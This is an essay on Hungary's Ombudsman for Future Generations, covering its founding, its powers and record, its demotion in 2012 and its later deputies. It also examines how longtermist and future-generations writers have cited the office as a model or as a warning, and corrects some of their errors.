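# Hungary's Ombudsman for Future Generations as an example in longtermist writing on institutional reform

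## The Hungarian office from its founding to today

The Ombudsman for Future Generations is a Hungarian public official whose job is to protect the interests of future people, in practice mostly by defending the environment. Hungary's parliament created the post in 2007 and filled it in May 2008. Until the end of 2011, the holder was an independent Commissioner with his own office, answerable only to parliament. Since January 2012, the holder has been a deputy commissioner in a larger human rights office, still called an ombudsman but with fewer powers. Campaigners for long-term policy have held up the early office as a model, and some longtermist writers treat its demotion as a warning. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority, largely because most people who will ever live may not have been born yet.

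The office's founders wanted a remedy for short-termism, the tendency of political institutions to favour near-term benefits over larger later ones. Politicians face voters every few years, and the people who will inherit a polluted aquifer or a store of nuclear waste cannot yet vote. In *Institutional representation of future generations*, a master's thesis on four such offices, Fodor (2013) cites the Hungarian legal scholar Boldizsár Nagy's view that future generations need actors "whose motivation is different from those waiting for re-election".

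An ombudsman is a public official who investigates complaints against authorities and usually recommends remedies without being able to impose them. Hungary elected its first ombudsmen in 1995, one with a general remit and others for national minorities and data protection. The law allowed parliament to add more, so campaigners for future generations could build on an existing type of office.

### The campaign and the deal of 2007

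In May 2000 the civic group Védegylet ("Protect the Future") proposed a draft bill for an ombudsman for future generations. László Sólyom, the first president of Hungary's Constitutional Court, wrote it. According to *An Institution for a Sustainable Future* (Debisso and Szabó, 2021), Sólyom thought the office needed independence, broad competences and the freedom to act without waiting for a complaint. He compared it to a child's guardian, because the unborn, like children, cannot defend their own rights. While the bill made no progress, Védegylet and other groups set up a shadow ombudsman, which took up environmental cases under the draft bill's rules and published annual reports.

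The fullest account of what followed is Tóth Ambrusné (2010), *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact*. She worked for the office as a legal adviser, and her source for the campaign was an interview with Benedek Jávor, a former member of Védegylet, so her account of it comes from the side that won. Two members of parliament submitted a bill between 2000 and 2002, but the plan needed a two-thirds majority and the main opposition party withheld its support. Védegylet tried again in 2006, an election year, expecting that few parties would want to be seen opposing such a noble cause. Two committees approved the bill, but the parliamentary term ended before a final vote.

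In 2007 Védegylet sought support from all five parliamentary parties at once. The Alliance of Free Democrats, which wanted to keep the state inexpensive, would not accept an additional institution, so the parties agreed to abolish the post of deputy civil rights commissioner. Fidesz, then the main opposition party, was won over because the new ombudsman would have strong powers to investigate state authorities, which its rivals then controlled. Members of the governing party had submitted the bill. The timing also helped, because a leaked speech in which the prime minister admitted withholding budget information before the election had soured Hungarian politics, and the parties wanted to show that they could still cooperate. Two prominent climate studies, the Stern Review and the fourth assessment of the UN's climate panel, had also just come out. Védegylet called a press conference straight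 after the parties' round table, so none of them could quietly back out.

By Tóth Ambrusné's count, 85 percent of the competences in the original proposal survived the bargaining, but the subject matter was narrowed. Védegylet had wanted an advocate for fairness between generations in general, and parliament passed a law about the right to a healthy environment. In *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, Krajnyák (2023) finds that the law refers to future generations themselves only in a small part of the text, on the long-term plans of local governments. Pensions, public debt and education were outside the mandate.

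Parliament passed the law almost unanimously in December 2007. Sólyom, by then President of the Republic, had the right to nominate the ombudsman. He did so without consulting the parties, which voted down his first three nominees. Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, won the necessary two-thirds majority in May 2008.

### What the independent Commissioner could do

Fülöp had a six-year term, two years longer than parliament's, and could be removed only by a two-thirds vote and for exceptional reasons. By the end of 2008 he had a staff of 35. More than half were lawyers, and the rest included biologists, economists, an engineer and a doctor.

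A case usually began with a complaint, which anyone could submit, but Fülöp could also open a case himself. He could not investigate an authority's decision if it had become final more than a year earlier, or if a court was reviewing it or had ruled on it. A team of lawyers and a scientist from the relevant field then gathered the facts. They could enter premises and read documents without a court's permission, and they sent drafts of their findings to every interested party for comment. The investigation ended with a published statement. If the team had found an impropriety, the statement included recommendations to the authority at fault, its superiors, or a private company. Recipients had to reply by a deadline but did not have to comply, and Fülöp often used the press to put pressure on them.

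So far this is ordinary ombudsman's work. The 2007 law added direct legal measures, which the lawmakers justified by the irreversible damage that slow or unlawful decisions can do to the environment:

- Fülöp could seek the suspension of an administrative decision that looked illegal on its face and threatened irreversible harm.
- He could call on any person or company to stop damaging the environment. If the answer did not satisfy him, he could ask a court to forbid the activity and make the polluter repair the damage.
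- He could appeal against environmental decisions, ask for judicial review, or join a lawsuit that somebody else had brought.

A judge still decided the disputes that reached court. Fülöp also used these powers sparingly. Krajnyák reports that suing polluters looked too much like doing the environmental authorities' job for them, which seemed to threaten the office's independence from the government.

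He also had a role in lawmaking. Ministries had to consult him on every bill that affected the environment, he could address parliament's committees and full sittings, and if the government ignored him he could ask the Constitutional Court to review the finished law. He could not veto a bill at any stage. Fodor's thesis, repeating an earlier source, lists a power to "veto actions" after an investigation, but that can only be a loose description of the measures against individual decisions and polluters. Unlike the Hungarian ombudsman, Israel's parliamentary commissioner for future generations, in office from 2001 to 2006, could ask a committee for time to study a bill. This let him delay the vote but not block it for good, which in practice gave him a suspensive veto.

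Even the right of consultation worked less well in practice. Ministries sometimes sent drafts too late for a serious answer, or did not send them at all. The law also gave Fülöp a part in preparing Hungary's positions in European Union negotiations, but by 2010 the government had still not given him the documents he needed for this.

### The record for 2008 and 2009

From mid-2008 to the end of 2009, the office received 422 complaints, opened 271 investigations and completed 97 of them. Fülöp issued statements in 37 cases and found improprieties in 26. Tóth Ambrusné acknowledges a substantial backlog and attributes it to staff having to set up the office while learning the work. In the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (2016), Fülöp recalled about 200 substantial cases a year. That is much closer to the roughly 180 investigations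 a year his office opened than to the roughly 65 it completed.

In its legislative work, the office received 119 government initiatives, took part in 81 consultations and made 17 proposals for new or amended laws. It filed one petition with the Constitutional Court.

The office received 266.8 million forints from the state budget in 2009 and 259.2 million in 2010, a little under a million euros a year at the exchange rates of the time. A figure of about 160 million forints also circulates. Tóth Ambrusné's figures for 2009 and 2010 are probably more reliable, because they are tied to specific years and come from inside the office.

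Tóth Ambrusné's example of a success is a building plan in Budapest's District XV. The municipality wanted to allow denser construction near a busy motorway, where noise and air pollution already exceeded the legal limits. Fülöp concluded that more flats and less green space would make the noise and air pollution worse, and that the plan was incompatible with sustainable development. His recommendation was enough to stop the municipality from passing the plan, and it ordered an impact assessment instead. Tóth Ambrusné thinks the office did best in cases like this, where the decision-makers were not environmental authorities and had several other interests to weigh.

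Fülöp was less successful with the power plant at Szerencs. The authorities had already approved the project, in the buffer zone of a World Heritage wine region, when a civic group complained about it. Fülöp's investigators found that growing energy grass for the plant would endanger the landscape that had earned the region its status, and that no authority had assessed the effect on the site. The supervisory authority rejected his recommendations, and a court sided with the authority. But his team had also noticed that Hungary was not applying the World Heritage Convention properly, and the culture ministry accepted his proposal for a World Heritage Act and let him help draft it.

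The ombudsman had mixed success against the government's larger plans. When a forestry bill loosened the rules on forest management, several members of parliament proposed amendments identical to his comments. He also published a critical statement on the 2010 state budget, wrote to the prime minister and held a conference, but the budget act did not change.

All of this comes from an article that was not peer reviewed, written by an employee about her employer, and she chose the cases. She also reports the backlog and the defeats, which makes the numbers easier to believe. It is harder to judge how much Fülöp contributed to the successes, because the District XV municipality may have had other reasons to hesitate.

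### The merger of 2012

In April 2010 Fidesz, under Viktor Orbán, won more than two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to write a new constitution without other parties' votes. It did so the following year. The Fundamental Law took effect on 1 January 2012, and on the same day a new ombudsman law merged the separate offices into one under a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. The ombudsmen for minorities and for future generations became deputies. The post of data protection ombudsman disappeared, and András Jóri recalls in *Az adatvédelmi biztos végnapjai* ("The last days of the data protection commissioner"; Jóri 2026) that he turned out to be the last person to hold it in Hungary. The reform therefore went beyond any quarrel with Fülöp and also affected ombudsmen with weaker powers than his.

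According to Krajnyák, the government's explanatory memorandum gave no reason for so large a change. Some legal scholars have since defended it, arguing that a growing number of ombudsmen would interpret rights differently and come into conflict. Fülöp had argued the opposite while the constitution was being prepared. Environmental cases involve transport, planning, energy and farming at once, and he doubted that a specialist could handle them from a subordinate position. He also asked the Constitutional Court to review the abolition of the old system. The court rejected the petition in June 2012 because the new Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, who had inherited it as Fülöp's legal successor, did not wish to pursue it.

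Fülöp had more success with the wording of the constitution. He had asked for a mention of future generations, and the Fundamental Law mentions them several times. It makes farmland, forests, water, biodiversity and cultural artefacts the "common heritage of the nation", which the state and everyone else must preserve for future generations. In the 2016 interview, he also said that hundreds of civic groups, religious organisations and some politicians had helped to prevent an attempt "to totally eradicate the Office".

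The accounts by Krajnyák and by Debisso and Szabó allow a comparison of the two arrangements:

| | Independent Commissioner, 2008–2011 | Deputy commissioner, since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The right to a healthy environment | The interests of future generations |
| Election | Two thirds of parliament, six years | The same |
| Investigations | Opened them himself | Proposes them to the Commissioner and takes part |
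| Constitutional Court | Petitioned it directly | Asks the Commissioner to petition |
| Polluters | Could demand that they stop, and sue them | No such power |
| Draft laws | Ministries had to consult him | Gives opinions through the Commissioner, may propose laws himself |

The deputy's formal remit is broader than Fülöp's was. Debisso and Szabó argue that a deputy may now take up the economy, health care or the national debt, though they concede that acting on so broad a reading must wait until the institution is better established. But in most of the other rows of the table, the deputy needs someone else's approval to do what Fülöp could do on his own authority. The law does, though, require a Commissioner who refuses a deputy's request for an investigation or a petition to explain why in the annual report to parliament.

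Fülöp resigned in August 2012, less than two years before the end of his term. *The Role of the Ombudsman*, a page by the merged office (AJBH, from its Hungarian initials), attributes his resignation to the merger. He was not bitter about the post afterwards, and said in 2016 that the deputy's work continued his own. He worried more about the wider decline of environmental protection, in which the authorities had lost independence and money and civic groups faced a hostile political climate.

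### The deputies

Parliament elected Marcel Szabó, a law professor, in October 2012. He worked largely through publicity and legal opinions. In 2013 he rallied civic groups against a plan for a mobile flood barrier that would have destroyed a stretch of riverside forest in Budapest. That year he and the Commissioner also objected when the town of Ózd shut off public standpipes because of poor families' debts. In 2014 he brought similar institutions from other countries to Budapest, where they agreed to form a Network of Institutions for Future Generations. He left in 2016 to become a judge of the Constitutional Court.

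His successor, Gyula Bándi, whom Krajnyák names as the incumbent in 2023, achieved his largest results before the same court. In 2017 the judges asked the deputy for a detailed opinion for the first time, in a case about selling protected nature areas. They held that the state could not sell these areas without guarantees for their preservation. A year later the President of the Republic used Bándi's arguments to successfully challenge a law that would have allowed unlimited drilling of wells.

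The forestry case shows how the indirect route works. In 2017 the government proposed amendments that put the economic use of forests ahead of conservation. Bándi told several parliamentary committees that the bill was unconstitutional, but parliament passed it unchanged. He then asked the Commissioner to challenge the law in the Constitutional Court. The Commissioner did so, and the court struck down several provisions in July 2020. Tóth Ambrusné reports nothing as far-reaching from the independent Commissioner's first year and a half.

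Parliament has been less receptive. In 2016 Szabó proposed that the country plant a tree for every newborn child. Parliament rejected the resolution, although the government announced its own tree-planting scheme in 2020. Bándi's 2019 proposal for stricter environmental liability had not become law four years later. The volume of casework also looks smaller than it was under Fülöp. Debisso and Szabó count 13 joint reports by the Commissioner and the deputy in 2020, compared with the 37 statements Fülöp issued in a year and a half, though the two kinds of document are not quite equivalent.

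Debisso and Szabó conclude that the merger did not weaken the protection of future generations and may have strengthened it. They have a stake in that conclusion, since Szabó had held the post and was a judge of the Constitutional Court when it handed down the rulings of 2017 to 2020. Still, those rulings are a matter of record. Their best argument is that up to 2021 no Commissioner had refused an investigation that the deputy wanted.

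However, this depends on who the Commissioner is. Népszava's *Az alapvető jogok biztosa tavaly még eltávolította a kirekesztésre figyelmeztető dokumentumokat* (2026) reports that the merged office took several documents off its website in November 2025. One was a warning by the deputy for national minorities about a law that lets municipalities protect their "local identity". That deputy has the same legal standing as the deputy for future generations, so a Commissioner who can remove one's warning could presumably remove the other's.

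The post's international work has meanwhile continued. In December 2024 the deputy commissioner invited ombudsman institutions from the region to a conference, which produced a statement on how such institutions can look after the needs of people not yet born. The statement, AJBH's *Budapest Declaration*, says that an ordinary ombudsman can defend long-term interests even without an express mandate. This is a more modest proposal than copying the independent Commissioner of 2008, and it would be much easier for other countries to adopt.

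### After the 2026 election

Imre Juhász was Commissioner when the warning disappeared. Parliament, still controlled by Fidesz, had chosen him to replace Ákos Kozma, who moved to the Constitutional Court in September 2025. Portfolio's *Hungarian MPs elect new Constitutional Court President, Prosecutor General* (2025) had announced Kozma's move in June.

On 12 April 2026 Fidesz lost the parliamentary election to the Tisza Party of Péter Magyar, who became prime minister. Tisza has more than two thirds of the seats, as Fidesz did in 2010, and has begun amending the constitution. By July, according to Népszava's *Kettős nyomás* (2026), an amendment had ended the terms of the President of the Republic and five constitutional judges. Juhász was still Commissioner in June, when he published a report on the local identity law that covered many of the same issues as the missing warning.

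Magyar told parliament in late June that a constitution-making process was in preparation. ICTJ's *Hungary Elects Supreme Court Judge Ousted by Orban as New President* (2026) reports that in August Tisza's lawmakers spoke of laying the foundations of a "new constitutional order". The deputy commissioner's post is based on an article of the Orbán-era Fundamental Law. Tisza has the votes to restore the independent Commissioner, leave the deputy's post in place, or abolish it.

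## The office as a model, 2008 to 2016: the World Future Council and the Oxford volume

Campaigners began recommending the Hungarian office to other countries while Fülöp was still setting it up. The most persistent worked for the World Future Council, a charitable foundation in Hamburg that has up to 50 prominent members and lobbies governments to protect long-term interests. Maja Göpel, a political economist, directed its work on "future justice".

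In *How to Protect Future Generations' Rights in European Governance*, Göpel and Arhelger (2010) compared commissioners and parliamentary committees in six countries. They called Hungary's office the "most notable precedent" for a European body but said it was not a blueprint, because its mandate covered only the environment, while Israel's commissioner had overseen twelve policy areas. Göpel made a similar case that year in the journal *Solutions*, and the Council reworked her article as a brochure, *Guarding our Future* (Göpel and Pearce, 2013). Under the heading *Guardians for Future Generations* on its Future Policy website, the Council calls for such ombudsmen at every level of government and quotes Fülöp, who had by then become one of its councillors.

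### The six criteria

Göpel and Arhelger argue that a guardian for future generations has to limit the abuse of power, make policymaking more efficient and cope with uncertainty about the future. They derive two criteria from each task.

To limit the abuse of power, an office needs independence and authority. Independence means that its head holds no post in another branch of government, and ideally that the office has its own legal basis. Authority, which Göpel and Arhelger call being "proficient", means having legally binding powers. They rated the Commissioner the most independent of the officials they compared, although parliament set his budget. They also described him as the only one with binding tools, which is too strong. Göpel even wrote in Solutions that he could order an activity to stop, when he could only demand that it stop and then try to persuade a court.

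The deputy commissioner does worse on both counts. Szabó describes the deputy's unit as "procedurally autonomous" in a chapter of *Representing the Absent* (Ruiz Fabri, Rosoux and Donati, 2023), but the deputy cannot open an investigation himself or take direct legal measures.

Efficient policymaking requires transparency and legitimacy. An office is transparent if it has a clear, direct mandate and regularly reports its results. Legitimacy comes from wide public support, and preferably the office should owe its existence to citizens. The independent Commissioner had a single constitutional right to protect and the support of Védegylet's campaign. The deputy still reports every year and can alert the public directly to a suspected harm, but his mandate is broader and therefore less clear. His legitimacy is harder to judge because he owes his post both to the government's merger and to the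 civic groups that fought to preserve the office.

The criteria for dealing with uncertainty are access to information and accessibility to citizens and experts. The independent Commissioner could examine any activity and was denied only state secrets, so companies could not withhold information as a business secret. Anyone could petition him. People can still complain to the merged office, but the deputy can see the files only if that office's Commissioner opens an investigation.

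By the Council's criteria, the merger did the most damage to independence and authority. Göpel and Arhelger say that an office is better equipped the more criteria it meets, but they do not say how much weight each deserves or ask whether an office is likely to last. Hungary did best in 2010 and lost its independent Commissioner about eighteen months later. In *Solutions*, Göpel had considered the risks, naming the budget as a weakness and the difficulty of removing the Commissioner as a strength. Neither made much difference once Fidesz and its allies had the votes to write a new constitution.

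### How the campaign described the demotion

Göpel and Pearce published their brochure thirteen months after the merger. They wrote that the new arrangement was "not a step back" for the legal protection of the ombudsman institution as a whole, though it reduced the green ombudsman's individual authority and international role. They reported Fülöp's resignation but still wrote, in the present tense, that the Hungarian Commissioner "enjoys the most independence". Their five-item checklist for a strong guardian omitted authority.

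They did not explain the omission. They may have lacked space, or they may have been tactful, since they thanked both Fülöp and Szabó for their help and quoted Szabó's call for such ombudsmen "all over the world". A later list by Pearce included the criterion again, as "proficient". But anyone who relied on the checklist in 2013 would have thought that the 2010 model was still in place.

The Council itself commissioned a franker report, *Establishing an EU 'Guardian for Future Generations'*, in which Nesbit and Illés (2015) wrote that the deputies had less power and fewer resources than the old commissioners. They concluded that an office of this kind should be independent of other commissioners, so that short-term and long-term approaches do not conflict. They also credited the independent Commissioner with preventing the privatisation of state forests, halting that of public water utilities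 and saving thousands of hectares of green space from construction. They took these achievements from the office's own annual report for 2011, and much of the analysis around them from an interview with Fülöp, so the list probably presents the record as favourably as possible.

Fülöp argued in a London talk, *The Necessity and Powers of Future Generations Organisations* (Fülöp, 2017), that such offices need independence, enough staff and money, and wide access to information. He did not ask for the power to give orders, although he had used direct legal measures himself. In his experience, authorities mostly accepted his office's non-binding recommendations because it had established the facts carefully. He also warned that an office might lose focus if its remit extended to pensions or childcare, whereas Göpel and Arhelger had regretted that the Hungarian mandate was so narrow.

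Fülöp's talk is less convincing on why these offices disappear. He pointed out that New Jersey and Israel had abolished theirs within a few years, and suggested, half seriously, that this was a sign of their success. But parliaments also abolish offices that have achieved little and have no one to defend them. In Hungary's case, Fülöp himself blamed economic pressure and the government's drive to centralise, neither of which was a reaction to his office's work.

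### The proposals for Europe and the UN

Védegylet took its idea to the European Parliament in 2008. Kinga Gál, a conservative member, and three colleagues collected signatures for a declaration asking the EU to consider giving the task to the European Ombudsman, adding it to a European Commissioner's portfolio, or assigning it to the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. They did not get enough signatures. Göpel and Arhelger blamed the approaching end of the parliamentary term and a lack of support from civic groups in Brussels.

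They also thought all three options were too weak, because present and future interests would compete inside one institution. They wanted a separate European Guardian, with a mandate based on the EU's treaty aims of promoting peace, its values and the well-being of its peoples. In 2012 Hungary adopted an arrangement very like the first option.

By 2015 the request had become more modest. Nesbit and Illés proposed an independent adviser to analyse new EU laws and review existing policy. They suggested starting with an agreement between the EU institutions and leaving legislation or treaty change for later. The EU did not create a guardian, but in December 2024 the European Commission gained a member responsible for intergenerational fairness, Glenn Micallef. His post is close to the second option of 2008, though he belongs to the executive that the guardian was meant to watch. Three months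 later, the School of International Futures' *Advancing LTG and IGF in the EU* (2025) was still making the basic case for long-term governance and intergenerational fairness.

At the UN, the campaigners wanted a High Commissioner for Future Generations. Governments narrowly rejected the proposal at the Rio+20 summit in 2012, according to González-Ricoy and Rey's *Enfranchising the future* (2019). The Secretary-General took up the idea again in a 2013 report on the needs of future generations, which lists the Hungarian office among its national examples.

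Szabó's Budapest conference of April 2014 was partly an attempt to build support for that proposal. D&T's *Model Institutions for a Sustainable Future* (2014) reported that representatives of similar bodies signed a memorandum in favour of a High Commissioner. They also endorsed a target for "innovative and powerful institutions" in the UN's next set of development goals. The goals the UN adopted in 2015 contain no such target.

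There was still no High Commissioner when Dirth and Kormann da Silva reviewed the field in *Building Our Common Future* (2022). By then the UN was discussing a special envoy and a declaration instead. Member states adopted the Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024 without creating a High Commissioner. SOIF's *DFG Implementation Handbook* (2024) looks ahead to a review in 2028.

### The Oxford volume and its Hungarian contributors

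Political philosophers were also considering which institutions would be worth having in principle. *Institutions for Future Generations* (González-Ricoy and Gosseries, 2016), published by Oxford University Press, collects seventeen proposals. In their introduction, *Designing institutions for future generations*, the editors distinguish future-focused institutions, which are specialised bodies such as an ombudsman for future generations, from future-beneficial ones, which are ordinary institutions redesigned to treat the future better, for example through youth quotas in parliament or new duties for pension funds. The editors also divide the causes of short-termism into gaps in knowledge, weak motivation and faulty institutions. The longtermist authors Tyler John and William MacAskill later borrowed this analysis.

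Their distinction helps show how far Hungarian ambitions have shifted. The independent Commissioner of 2008 was a future-focused institution, whereas the deputy commissioner's 2024 conference urged ordinary ombudsmen to look after long-term interests without any special mandate, which is a future-beneficial reform.

Several people close to the office helped produce the volume. Fülöp was one of its reviewers. Szabó contributed a chapter on a Common Heritage Fund while he was deputy commissioner, though the list of contributors gives him his predecessor's title of Parliamentary Commissioner. Axel Gosseries, one of the editors, had written about the new office in 2008 with Benedek Jávor of Védegylet, in *Speaking for the Voiceless* (Gosseries and Jávor, 2008). Jávor was also Tóth Ambrusné's source for the campaign, and Göpel and Arhelger thank him for his help. Much of the early English-language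 writing on the office can therefore be traced to three people who had campaigned for it or held it. Their accounts may well be accurate, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

### Beckman and Uggla's case for an office that cannot compel

In the volume's chapter on ombudsmen, *An Ombudsman for Future Generations, Legitimate and Effective?* (2016), the Stockholm political scientists Beckman and Uggla argue that an ombudsman's inability to punish or compel anyone is an advantage. Parliaments and governments have less to fear from such an office, so they are more likely to accept it. It is also easier to reconcile with different theories of democratic legitimacy, since elected politicians remain free to reject its advice. Beckman and Uggla answer the objection that an office without power will achieve nothing by giving examples of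 ombudsmen in other fields who made a political difference. They claim only that this happens in some cases, and conclude that an ombudsman for future generations could be feasible, democratically acceptable and potentially effective.

The independent Commissioner does not quite fit Beckman and Uggla's premise. His direct legal measures went beyond recommendations, and Hungary's parliament accepted them almost unanimously. Fidesz even supported the post because of its strong investigative powers. So a parliament will sometimes agree to more than their argument suggests.

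A parliament may not keep tolerating a strong office. González-Ricoy and Rey, citing the political scientist Graham Smith, report that Israel's commissioner lost his post partly because he seemed to have too much authority to interfere with parliament. Göpel and Pearce give budgetary reasons instead. The Hungarian merger doesn't show whether strong powers put an office at risk, because it also included ombudsmen with weaker powers.

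The Hungarian record mostly supports Beckman and Uggla on effectiveness. A recommendation was enough to stop the building plan in District XV, and Fülöp rarely used his direct legal measures. The deputy commissioner, who has no such measures, is closer to the office Beckman and Uggla describe. In December 2014 Szabó published a statement against a plan to transfer management of nature reserves from the national park directorates to authorities with other priorities. The next year the Constitutional Court annulled the relevant clauses before the law was promulgated. According to Szabó's chapter in *Representing the Absent*, the judges cited his statement as a persuasive source. He wrote the chapter as a member of the same court, but the annulment itself is not in doubt.

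This success and the later victories over forests and protected land all depended on the court, which could compel parliament when Szabó could not. The deputy's influence is therefore greatest where judges with binding powers are willing to listen to him. That weakens the argument from legitimacy, because an unelected official who helps unelected judges overturn a law invites much the same objection as one who could block it himself.

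### Who authorises a spokesman for the unborn?

People who do not yet exist cannot appoint an ombudsman or dismiss a bad one. González-Ricoy and Rey warn that someone who claims to speak for future people may use that claim to pursue his own agenda. They also cite Smith for the objection that future people will not have a single set of interests, so a small office of experts may represent them badly. To address these problems, Smith favours involving the public in the office's work, as do Beckman and Uggla. González-Ricoy and Rey give the Hungarian complaints system as an example.

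Fülöp relied on much the same answer. In an interview with the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, he called his approach "more pragmatic than philosophical". He believed that local communities knew their own environmental problems best, and that open discussion would filter out selfish interests. That may be true of a polluted river, but it is less obvious when residents object to new flats that future residents might want. The complaints system gave the office a constituency of living people, which helps with political support, but it gave future people no control over their spokesman.

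Another reply is to limit the office to interests that almost anyone will have, whatever else they value. Clean water and healthy soil qualify more easily than a particular level of pensions or public debt. On this view the narrow mandate of 2007, which Göpel saw as a limitation, is easier to justify than the deputy's broad one.

Attempts to protect an office can also undermine its legitimacy. Beckman and Uggla suggest writing such an office into the constitution. González-Ricoy and Rey object that it is legitimate because elected politicians created it and can abolish it. Hungary has tried both arrangements. An ordinary statute created the independent Commissioner's post, while the Fundamental Law provides for the deputy, who has fewer powers. The constitution gives the deputy little protection, however, because the winning side in Hungarian elections regularly gets enough seats to amend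 it.

Beckman has since argued against a more ambitious claim, that democracy requires institutions for future generations because today's decisions affect them. In his chapter of *Representing the Absent*, he grants for the sake of argument that everyone affected ought to be included. But he says inclusion has no democratic value unless people also have a say over the constitution, which determines what they may decide. A colony with free elections is not self-governing if a foreign power limits what its parliament can do. Future people cannot have a say over the constitution, because they cannot take part in a revolution or a founding act, and any representative appointed for them today has only the powers that existing law allows. Beckman concludes that democratic legitimacy cannot require such institutions, although justice between generations might still require them.

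This is compatible with his earlier chapter, which argued only that democracy permits an ombudsman. Beckman assumes that inclusion without constitutional power counts for nothing, but one could equally say that it counts for something. He also admits that living people, too, exercise constitutional power through legal institutions with limits. He answers that the officials who ultimately decide what counts as valid law are always living people, but concedes that it is "not really clear" what follows from this. In *The Four-Branches Model of Government* (2021), Tremmel continues to argue for offices that represent future citizens, with designs that vary by country.

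The deputy commissioner can largely avoid this dispute. Because the Fundamental Law already protects natural resources for future generations, he can defend that protection in court without claiming that the unborn belong to the electorate. His critics can reply that Fidesz and its allies passed the Fundamental Law without any opposition party's votes.

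## The office as a warning in Britain: Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2018

In *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making*, published in *Futures* in February 2018, Jones, O'Brien and Ryan examined how Britain could give future people a voice. They were more cautious about the Hungarian office than the World Future Council was, and they treated the independent Commissioner's fate as a warning.

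Jones, O'Brien and Ryan came to the question from the study of catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill about a tenth of the world's population or do comparable damage. These include existential risks, which could end civilisation or the human species. They worried most about new technologies such as synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. A country that reduces such a risk pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to foreigners and people not yet born, so governments have little reason to act. Earlier writers had considered how to represent future people on climate change and resource depletion, but had mostly overlooked technological risks.

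### Six institutions and three measures of success

Jones and colleagues compared six institutions, which they describe as follows:

| Institution | Dates | Form | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future | 1993– | Committee of 17 members of parliament | Research and advice |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | Commissioner within parliament | Advice, proposing and vetoing laws |
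| Scotland's Futures Forum | 2005– | Company set up by parliament | Research and public debate |
| Hungary's Commissioner | 2008–2012 | Independent official | Investigation, legal enforcement |
| Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures | 2009– | Think tank in the prime minister's office | Research and training |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | 2016– | Independent official | Binding recommendations |

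Jones and colleagues judged these bodies by their impact on decisions, their contribution to public debate and their longevity. Finland's committee did best. It had lasted longest, and the government tended to adopt its responses to official reports on the future. They attribute this to cross-party support and to the committee having enough power to make a difference but not enough to provoke a serious challenge.

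Anderson (2018) is less impressed with the committee in *Protecting the interests of future generations*. It had a staff of three and no role in scrutinising legislation, and ambitious politicians often thought it a poor use of their time. Successive governments had also resisted making it permanent, which suggests that even a weak body can meet opposition.

The other three surviving bodies offered less guidance. Singapore's ruling party had been in power for half a century and could plan without much fear of losing an election. The Scottish forum had held more than a hundred events in five years, but their effect on policy was hard to judge. The Welsh commissioner had only just started work. Rose and Hoffmann (2026) explain in *Democratic Governance for the Future* that a Welsh public body can refuse the commissioner's recommendations if it has a good reason or prefers another course of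 action.

### The account of Hungary

Jones and colleagues call the independent Commissioner one of the strongest representatives of future generations yet created. They praise his openness, his support from civic groups and his independence, since candidates could not have belonged to a political party in the previous four years. They object that he dealt only with the environment and spent too much effort on individual complaints, and that the office did not last.

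They think his interventions against business and government probably created pressure to weaken him. They add that politicians may never have had much sympathy for his goals, and that too few citizens knew about the office to defend it. They offer no direct evidence for these explanations. Rose and Hoffmann report that Fülöp was in conflict with a wealthy supporter of Orbán's government by the time he resigned. This fits the first explanation, but Rose and Hoffmann do not connect the conflict with the merger.

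The paper also contains several errors about Hungary. The least serious is the closing date of 2012, since the text says that the office lost most of its powers rather than closing. The date still matters because longevity is one of the paper's three measures, and demotion is a lesser failure than abolition. The deputy commissioner was still at work in 2026. In a report for Avosetta, a network of environmental lawyers, he describes commenting on a coalition's plans for a new climate act. The coalition has more than 180 member organisations.

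The error about the caseload matters more. Jones and colleagues write that investigations often led to "legal cases taken by the Commissioner", over 200 a year, and cite the World Future Council's Future Policy website. The number probably goes back to Fülöp, one of the Council's councillors, who gave a very similar one in a 2016 interview with the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development. He was talking about complaints his office handled, not lawsuits, which were rare.

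This mistake makes the ombudsman look like a public prosecutor who took somebody to court almost every working day, and makes the political backlash seem more natural than it was. The complaint about wasted effort is still partly right, given the office's backlog.

Jones and colleagues also refer to the Hungarian ombudsman's ability "to enforce rulings", although only a court could do that. A poster by the research project Converge describes him more accurately as a watchdog with full access to official information but "no administrative power". Other British writers made similar mistakes. FDSD's *Hungarian Parliament's Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, the Ombudsman for Future Generations* (2014) says the earlier office could stop environmentally damaging legislation, but it never had that power.

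### Israel's commission

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its commission in 2001 on the initiative of a single member from a small liberal party. Shlomo Shoham, a former judge, became commissioner for a five-year term. He had up to four staff and about €400,000 a year.

His suspensive veto came from his right to be heard. According to Rose and Hoffmann, the Knesset sent him every bill that was not secret, and the committee in charge had to invite him to assess any that he thought would clearly affect future generations. He decided how long he needed for an assessment, which gave him the most leverage over urgent bills, such as those affecting the budget.

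Shoham was careful with this power, because a simple majority of the Knesset could abolish his office. He once threatened informally to use it, which helped a law integrating disabled children into ordinary schools pass quickly. He and his staff launched 166 legislative initiatives, of which 93 succeeded. After his term ended in 2006, the Knesset left the post vacant, contrary to its own law, and abolished it in 2010.

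Jones and colleagues cite a research paper by the Knesset for the complaint that the commission had too much authority. This is better evidence than they have for Hungary, because Israeli politicians themselves named the office's powers as a reason. However, Jones and colleagues describe Shoham's power to delay as an effective veto over bills that harmed future generations, and their table lists it simply as a veto.

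### The lesson and the dilemma

Jones and colleagues conclude from Hungary and Israel that institutions "given too much power, too early in their lifespan, tend to face rejection". But they also think that a body without power is no use to future generations, and that protecting those generations would take changes so large that present-day politics could hardly accommodate them. Reformers therefore have to choose between feasible bodies that will achieve too little and effective ones that politicians will not accept. Jones and colleagues chose feasibility because they think a small step is better than none and may lead to larger ones.

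The lesson rests on only two cases, and none of the six bodies began with weak powers and later gained strong ones. One of the paper's British examples also complicates it. The UK Sustainable Development Commission examined government departments' plans and often disagreed with official policy, but it could only advise. The government abolished it in 2010, which was easy because the commission had no basis in statute. Jones and colleagues suspect that the government did so partly because of the commission's criticism, which would suggest that even a body with only advisory powers may be abolished for criticising the government.

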